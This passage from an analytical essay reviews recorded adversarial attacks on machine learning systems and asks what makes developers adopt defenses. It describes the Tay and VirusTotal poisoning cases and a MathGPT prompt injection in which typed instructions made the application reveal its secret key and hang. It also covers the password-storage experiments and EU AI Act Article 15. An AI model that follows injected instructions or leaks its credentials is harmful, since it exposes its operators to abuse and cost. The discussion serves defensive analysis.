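MITRE ATLAS records tests as well as real attacks. Of the ten cases numbered 8 to 17, six are tests by researchers or red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. One of the other four is an ordinary software attack, against which no adversarial defense would have helped. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of the machine learning library PyTorch, and it stole files from the computers that installed it.

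Two more of the ten caused real harm through a model. Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and a group of users coordinated to feed it racist and offensive language until it repeated such things to innocent people. This was a poisoning attack that required no knowledge of machine learning. Raff and colleagues think that having a person review the incoming data and each update would have greatly reduced the risk, and would have cost far less than building a robust version of Tay. Checking training data before use is a standard defense against poisoning, so a very simple adversarial defense did fit this attack.

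In the second case, a man collected stolen identities, obtained forged driving licences with his own photograph on them, and applied for unemployment benefits in California. The identity-checking company ID.me compared his selfie with the photograph on the licence. They matched, and some of the false claims moved forward. The face recognition model was right, because both pictures showed the same man. A perfectly robust model would have matched them too. The system needed a way to detect that the licence was fake.

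The best-known case of poisoning in the security industry involves VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, McAfee researchers discovered that someone had used a code-rewriting tool to produce many variants of one piece of ransomware. Several antivirus vendors classified the variants as that ransomware, even though most of them wouldn't run.

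It's less clear that the uploads damaged any model. One version of the original record, in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, states that the files poisoned the dataset that models use to recognise this ransomware. Another version at Hack Liberty states only that the files could poison the models. Bad examples in a dataset don't necessarily make a model perform worse, and a vendor could have filtered out most of these by testing whether each file ran before training on it.

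The VirusTotal case still seems at odds with the judgment of Raff and colleagues that the probability of poisoning is about zero. They report that they looked for poisoning by attackers without inside knowledge and found none, though the catalogue they searched included VirusTotal. They may have excluded it under their rule against cases without a detailed reference. It seems fairer to say that poisoning is plausible wherever strangers supply the training data, but that nobody has shown how much harm it did in this case.

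In malware detection, too, the difference between guessing and computing gradients can be small. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection that real attackers don't use gradients. It describes an attacker who changes a file at random, tries several versions, keeps the one that works best and starts again from there. A gradient attack is nearly the same procedure, except that the gradient identifies the promising changes in advance. An attacker who keeps guessing for long enough may end up with much the same file. Guessing requires only patience and a detector to test against, so a company that sells its detector to the public is not much safer if attackers don't use gradients.

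### What language models changed

The remaining case in that run of ten involves MathGPT, an early application built on the language model GPT-3. Users typed in a mathematical problem, GPT-3 wrote a program to solve it, and the application ran the program. Someone who suspected this typed instructions instead of a problem. According to MITRE ATLAS, the application revealed the secret key it used to access GPT-3, and later stopped responding until the server restarted. An attacker could have used the key to run up the application's bill.

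This attacker was guessing, as the practitioners at the seminar said, and still succeeded. To evade an image classifier by computation, an attacker has to obtain a model or build a substitute, then write software to search for the right change. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, who led the AI team at the security company Sophos, making a similar point about cybercrime in general. He said that the optimisation takes little effort, and that the hard part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving obvious marks. A prompt injection, however, can be a sentence in plain English, so the finding that real attackers prefer simple tactics is a warning to companies with language model applications, even though it is reassuring for those that run image classifiers.

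Most defenses against an attack like the one on MathGPT aren't adversarial defenses. The application could have run the generated programs on an isolated machine that held no keys, with a time limit on each program. The model would have been just as easy to fool, but the attacker would have gained almost nothing. A guardrail that detects suspicious instructions might also have helped, until the attacker found a phrasing it missed. The prompt injection that Cursor fixed in its coding tool also let an attacker run code, so the same kind of isolation would limit the damage there.

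Isolation works less well when the dangerous ability is the purpose of the product. The programs that GPT-3 wrote for MathGPT could do their calculations without access to the key. But an assistant that answers a bank's customer emails has to be able to read them and send replies. The bank can have staff approve each reply, which uses up some of the time the assistant was meant to save, or it can rely on guardrails and accept that some injections will get through. For these systems, the available defenses reduce the risk without removing it, and the more effective ones make the product less useful.

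### Why the records are incomplete

An attack appears in a public record only if somebody notices that the model went wrong, decides that the cause was deliberate, and tells the public. None of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. Deciding whether a failure was deliberate is often hard, as with the self-driving vehicles that misread images in Grosse and colleagues' survey. A bank that refunds the victims and retrains its model gains nothing by announcing the attack. Laws on reporting data breaches may not require it to do so either, because a thief can get a payment approved without taking any personal data. Outsiders who spot a problem may have nowhere to report it, since more than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues checked offered no channel.

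If these stages are independent, the chance *s* that an attack gets into the records is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose that companies notice 20% of attacks, recognise half of those as deliberate and publicise a tenth of the rest. Then *s* is 1%. If the records contain no attacks of some kind, the largest number of attacks that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

$$N_{\max}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-s)}\approx\frac{3}{s}$$

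With *s* at 1%, an empty record is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300 attacks. Undercounting raises the upper limit but leaves the lower one at zero. A vendor who argues that attacks must be common because so few come to light has therefore shown only that they could be common. To show that they are, someone would have to search a sample of real traffic with a method that could recognise them.

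*s* also differs greatly between attacks. Tay failed in public, and almost any attack like it would make the news, so the small number of recorded cases suggests that there are few such attacks. Membership inference and model stealing leave the model working normally, so the victim may never find out. The records are therefore almost no help in estimating how common those two attacks are.

A catalogue of attacks can also contain too many demonstrations and too few crimes. Researchers publish their successful attacks because publishing is their job, which is why six of the ten cases in the MITRE ATLAS run were tests. Companies that sell protection also have a reason to publicise frightening examples. Counting a catalogue's entries therefore won't show how often either demonstrations or crimes occur.

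A company can often estimate how much evasion it faces better from its own accounts than from any public record. Suppose that the bank handles a million payments a month and its investigators find 200 thefts that the fraud model approved. Some of the thieves may have disguised their payments, and others may just have been lucky. But if customers report nearly every theft, successful evasion can't have affected more than 200 payments, or 0.02%. With the costs in the earlier break-even example, that rate would justify giving up at most 1.4 points of accuracy for a defense with 70% robust accuracy. This limit holds whether or not any of the thieves computed a gradient. The bank can't set a similar limit for attacks that extract information, because customers won't report them.

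## Experiments and rules: what makes developers add protection

None of the evidence so far comes from experiments. The interviews suggest that practitioners do what a project requires, and that hardly any project had required an adversarial defense. Nobody appears to have tested this by requiring a defense from some machine learning teams and not others, but a group at the University of Bonn has run that kind of experiment several times with software developers who had to store passwords.

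### Forty students and a registration page

A website should store a hash of each user's password, never the password in readable form. A hash is the output of a function that is practically impossible to reverse. Before hashing, the program should add a random value called a salt to each password, so that identical passwords get different hashes. The function should also be slow, so that someone who steals the database can't quickly test billions of guesses.

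Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues studied 20 computer science students in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017). Their *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018) reported on 40, including most of the first group. Each student got €100 and up to eight hours to build the registration page of a social network. The researchers told half the students to store the passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use.

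Twelve of the 20 students who were asked for security provided at least some. None of the 20 who weren't asked did, although two of them tried and gave up. Eight of those 20 didn't know that hashing and salting mattered. Others knew but still built insecure pages. Three of them cared more about getting the page to work, and two said that security wasn't part of the task.

### Freelancers who thought the job was real

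Fifteen of the 28 students who stored passwords insecurely said they would have done better for a real employer. To check this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers, with a median of eight years' programming experience, to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photos. They offered either €100 or €200, and either asked for secure storage or didn't mention it. (Everyone got €200 in the end.)

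*Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) later repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew they were taking part in research. The table shows how many developers in each group submitted work that stored the passwords securely. For the 2019 study, it counts first submissions and leaves out one freelancer who suspected that the job was part of a study.

| Developers | Not asked for security | Asked for security |
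|---|---|---|
| Students | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers offered €100 | 1 of 11 | 5 of 9 |
| Freelancers offered €200 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 12 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

In the 2019 study, asking for security raised the share of secure submissions from 19% to 62% (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests). Part of that difference could be because freelancers who felt unsure about security didn't take the job. When the offer mentioned security, 25 of 51 freelancers accepted, compared with 23 of 32 when it didn't.

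A later step in the experiment avoids this problem. When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, the researchers replied that they had noticed and asked for secure storage. Fifteen freelancers who had received no security instruction got this message, and 11 of them then stored the passwords securely. The same people had left the protection out a few days earlier, so a difference between groups can't explain the change. Including three others who got the message, the freelancers took a median of just over three hours to respond with new code.

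The effect of money is less clear. Half of the freelancers offered €200 submitted secure code the first time, against 30% of those offered €100. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with about 20 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a small harm to a benefit of nearly 50 percentage points. Pay did affect whether people accepted the secure version of the job: 11 of 31 accepted it for €100, and 14 of 20 for €200. One freelancer who was asked to add security afterwards wanted another €20.

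Employees usually can't refuse a task because it pays too little, but they can neglect something else. The experiment also tested only a fee for one person's work, so it is weak evidence about the budgets that security leaders control, which have to cover specialists and computing as well.

Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) report in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* that developers employed by companies chose better methods than students or freelancers, but that their behaviour, too, depended on whether someone had asked for security.

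### What people deliver to a client who can't check

The fake start-up's staff pretended to know nothing about security and accepted anything that looked scrambled. By the end, 14 of the 43 freelancers had still not stored the passwords securely. Some had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and others had encrypted the passwords, so anyone who found the key could recover them all. Another 18 had hashed the passwords but made mistakes, such as using the outdated function MD5 or leaving out the salt. Only 11 scored six out of seven on the researchers' scale, which counts as good industry practice.

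Many of the freelancers with poor solutions were confident in them. One used a fast hash without a salt and called the result "almost impossible to compromise". Most developers will add some protection if asked, but much of it will be poor if the person asking can't judge its quality.

Planning the work helps only a little. Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, gave 138 developers a password task that didn't mention security and told 61 of them to write a specification first. That group averaged 1.03 points on the seven-point scale, against 0.47 for the rest, and only two of the 138 reached six. Some low scores reflect confusion about the task, since 15 participants wrote code that only checked whether a password contained suitable characters. Even so, a specification helps little if the developer doesn't know what to put in it.

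### Why models are harder than passwords

These experiments support the interviewees' account of their own behaviour, but we should not expect a similar jump from 19% to 62% if clients started asking for adversarial defenses.

Password storage has a settled solution that suits both a bank and a photo-sharing site. A developer can add the hashing function bcrypt with a few lines of code, which also generate the salt, and users can still log in exactly as before. Making a fraud model robust would take a data scientist more than three hours, because they first have to decide which attacks matter and how to measure a change to a payment. The defense may then make the model less accurate, and testing it requires someone who can attack it well.

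A team given a vague request will probably add something that, like Base64, provides little or no protection. It might install a defense that works only through gradient masking, or train with differential privacy at an ε so large that it guarantees almost nothing. Either would look fine to a client who didn't know what to ask.

On the other hand, some measures for protecting models are nearly as simple as hashing. Limiting the number of queries and returning a decision instead of a score don't require retraining. The password results are most likely to apply to measures like these.

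An experiment could settle much of this by explicitly asking some teams, but not others, to add a defense. About one in 20 of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had ever implemented one. If the request raised that share to one in five, the trial would need about 75 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the request had as large an effect as it did in the study of freelancers and passwords, 20 teams in each group would be enough.

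### An hour of poisoning a chatbot

Kakkad and colleagues ran the closest thing to a before-and-after study of adversarial machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. They wrote two capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, puzzles in which players exploit a computer system to reveal a hidden code. Fifteen students took part for $50 each. They were recruited as "security or CTF enthusiasts". Ten specialised in information security, and only two had a background in AI.

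In the first challenge, students trained a text classifier in the ordinary way, typing in example sentences until it was at least 80% confident about six test cases. In the second, they tried to poison a bakery's chatbot by feeding it misleading messages, so that it would stop recognising orders for a particular cookie. They had 15 minutes for each challenge. Twelve of the 15 students solved the first and none solved the second.

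The researchers measured students' opinions before and after the exercise. Afterwards, more students disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought that such challenges were a good way to learn about machine learning. Their interest in machine learning didn't change, and they became slightly less convinced that the challenges were good for learning security. The study had no comparison group, and students who have just spent an hour on an exercise about attacking models can guess which answers its designers hope for.

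Kakkad and colleagues didn't test what the students knew about poisoning, and they report no follow-up on what the students did later. The exercise covered an attack but didn't ask anyone to build a defense. It shows that a short puzzle can make security students a little more aware of the subject, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a data scientist who did the same hour-long exercise would go on to check training data.

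### Mink and colleagues' recommendations

Mink and colleagues recommend putting security advocates on machine learning teams, making someone responsible for protecting models, improving the teaching material and building defenses into common libraries. No published study seems to have tested any of these changes by comparing a team's use of defenses before and after. The password experiments provide indirect evidence on all four.

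**A security advocate** would notice that protection is missing and ask for it, much as the fake start-up did when it wrote back to its freelancers. Asking worked on 11 of 15 people. But the start-up's staff couldn't judge the answers, and only four of the 18 freelancers who got the message reached a score of six. An advocate who knows no more about adversarial machine learning than the rest of the team would probably get similar results.

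Some evidence also supports making someone responsible for security. Ten freelancers said the client should put security in the task description, and one asked where the requirements mentioned it. A few of the ten were in groups that had been asked for security from the start, so a line in a task description can go unread. Assigning responsibility is more likely to work if the person responsible also reviews the result.

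The case for better teaching is weaker. Among the 40 students, those who had taken more security classes did not store passwords significantly more securely, and neither did those who had stored passwords before. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The type of material may matter more than the amount, because all 12 students who succeeded had copied code from the internet. If the machine learning tutorials that people copy from included a sensible data check or a query limit, some of those people would get a defense without having studied the subject.

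The students' results also help explain why it matters how a library offers protection. Half of them used Spring, a programming framework that includes secure password storage as an option, and the other half had to build the storage themselves. When the researchers didn't mention security, none of the ten Spring users switched the option on. When they did mention it, seven of ten Spring users stored passwords securely, and all seven scored six. The five students who succeeded without Spring scored between two and six. The option improved password storage, but only for students who had already decided to make it secure. This fits what happened with tools such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which none of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had heard of, even though it is free.

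Adversarial training would be a poor default for a machine learning library. It would reach every user, but it would also reduce accuracy and require more computation for all of them, including users with no attackers, such as a shop forecasting its sales. Warnings may be a better compromise. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an experiment by Gorski and colleagues with 53 GitHub users, in which 73% of those who saw a security warning with advice improved their insecure code. A machine learning library could warn developers who are about to put a model online with no limit on queries.

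### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

A law can require protection from every organisation of a certain kind, whereas most of these practitioners have never had a client require it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

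High-risk systems include those used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. The list expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Article 15 would therefore apply to the bank's credit-scoring model but not to its fraud model, which thieves try to fool every day. The Act classifies systems mainly by the harm they could do to people's safety and rights, so the ones it calls high-risk aren't always the ones attackers have most reason to fool.

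The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Many of the interviewees couldn't say who was responsible. The rule makes clear which company is mainly responsible, but not which team inside it has to do the work.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law called the Digital Omnibus had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. So there is no evidence yet about how Article 15 affects models.

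In January 2025, the UK government department DSIT published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the European standards body ETSI used as the basis for a technical specification. The code's 13 principles match the barriers in the interviews quite closely. Under the code, organisations should include AI security in staff training, consider attacks such as poisoning and membership inference when they assess threats, test models before release and monitor them afterwards, but they can choose which defenses to use. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that companies can be certified against, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate doesn't show how well any particular model withstands an attack.

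### Defenses or documents

The words "where appropriate" give providers wide discretion. A company could write a risk assessment, conclude that adversarial training isn't appropriate, and comply without changing its model. Sometimes that would be the right outcome, given the defense's drawbacks. The company would also have done more than practitioners who never considered the question, because someone would have had to name the likely attackers and write down why they don't matter.

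But a provider could also use the same document to justify doing nothing about a serious risk, and few outsiders would check it, because providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses. The system's buyers are therefore in much the same position as the start-up that accepted Base64.

Experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, suggests that organizations respond to new rules fastest by changing documents such as notices, which are easy to add and which regulators can see from outside. In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling and colleagues (2019) followed 6,579 popular websites around the time the law took effect in May 2018. Nearly three quarters of the sites with a privacy policy updated it, and the share of websites showing a cookie notice rose by 16 percentage points to 62%. But the researchers concluded that users still lacked working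 ways to refuse the processing of their data.

The GDPR has changed code as well. It requires "appropriate" security measures, much as Article 15 does, and doesn't mention hashing passwords. But in 2018, the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, Germany, fined the chat platform Knuddels €20,000 for storing passwords in plain text, after attackers stole the data of about 330,000 users. The company improved its security. The authority could act on such a general rule because people in the field agree on how to store passwords, and because the theft had become public.

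An authority would have difficulty enforcing Article 15 against a poorly defended credit model, because experts disagree about whether the protection is worth losing eight points of accuracy, and a membership inference attack leaves no sign that would prompt an investigation.

In one experiment, telling developers to follow the law was clearly not enough to make them build secure sites. Naiakshina and colleagues describe the study, in which Bau and colleagues hired a handful of freelancers to build a photo-sharing site for youth sports and told them to follow legal regulations and protect sensitive contact details. The freelancers' sites were less secure than those of start-ups, and there was a wide gap between what the freelancers knew about storing passwords and what they built. The experiment had no comparison group without the instruction, so it can't show whether mentioning the law helped.

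Hallett and colleagues also conclude that giving developers lists of requirements isn't working. Their experiment doesn't test this, since they gave nobody a list. The developers had failed to remember or look up existing guidance. A standard that a customer or regulator checks might work better, particularly if it specified a test, such as reporting a model's accuracy under a named attack. But companies might then build defenses against only that attack. Several published defenses that scored well on a standard benchmark did worse against a different attack, so a useful standard would also have to require testing by someone free to choose the method.
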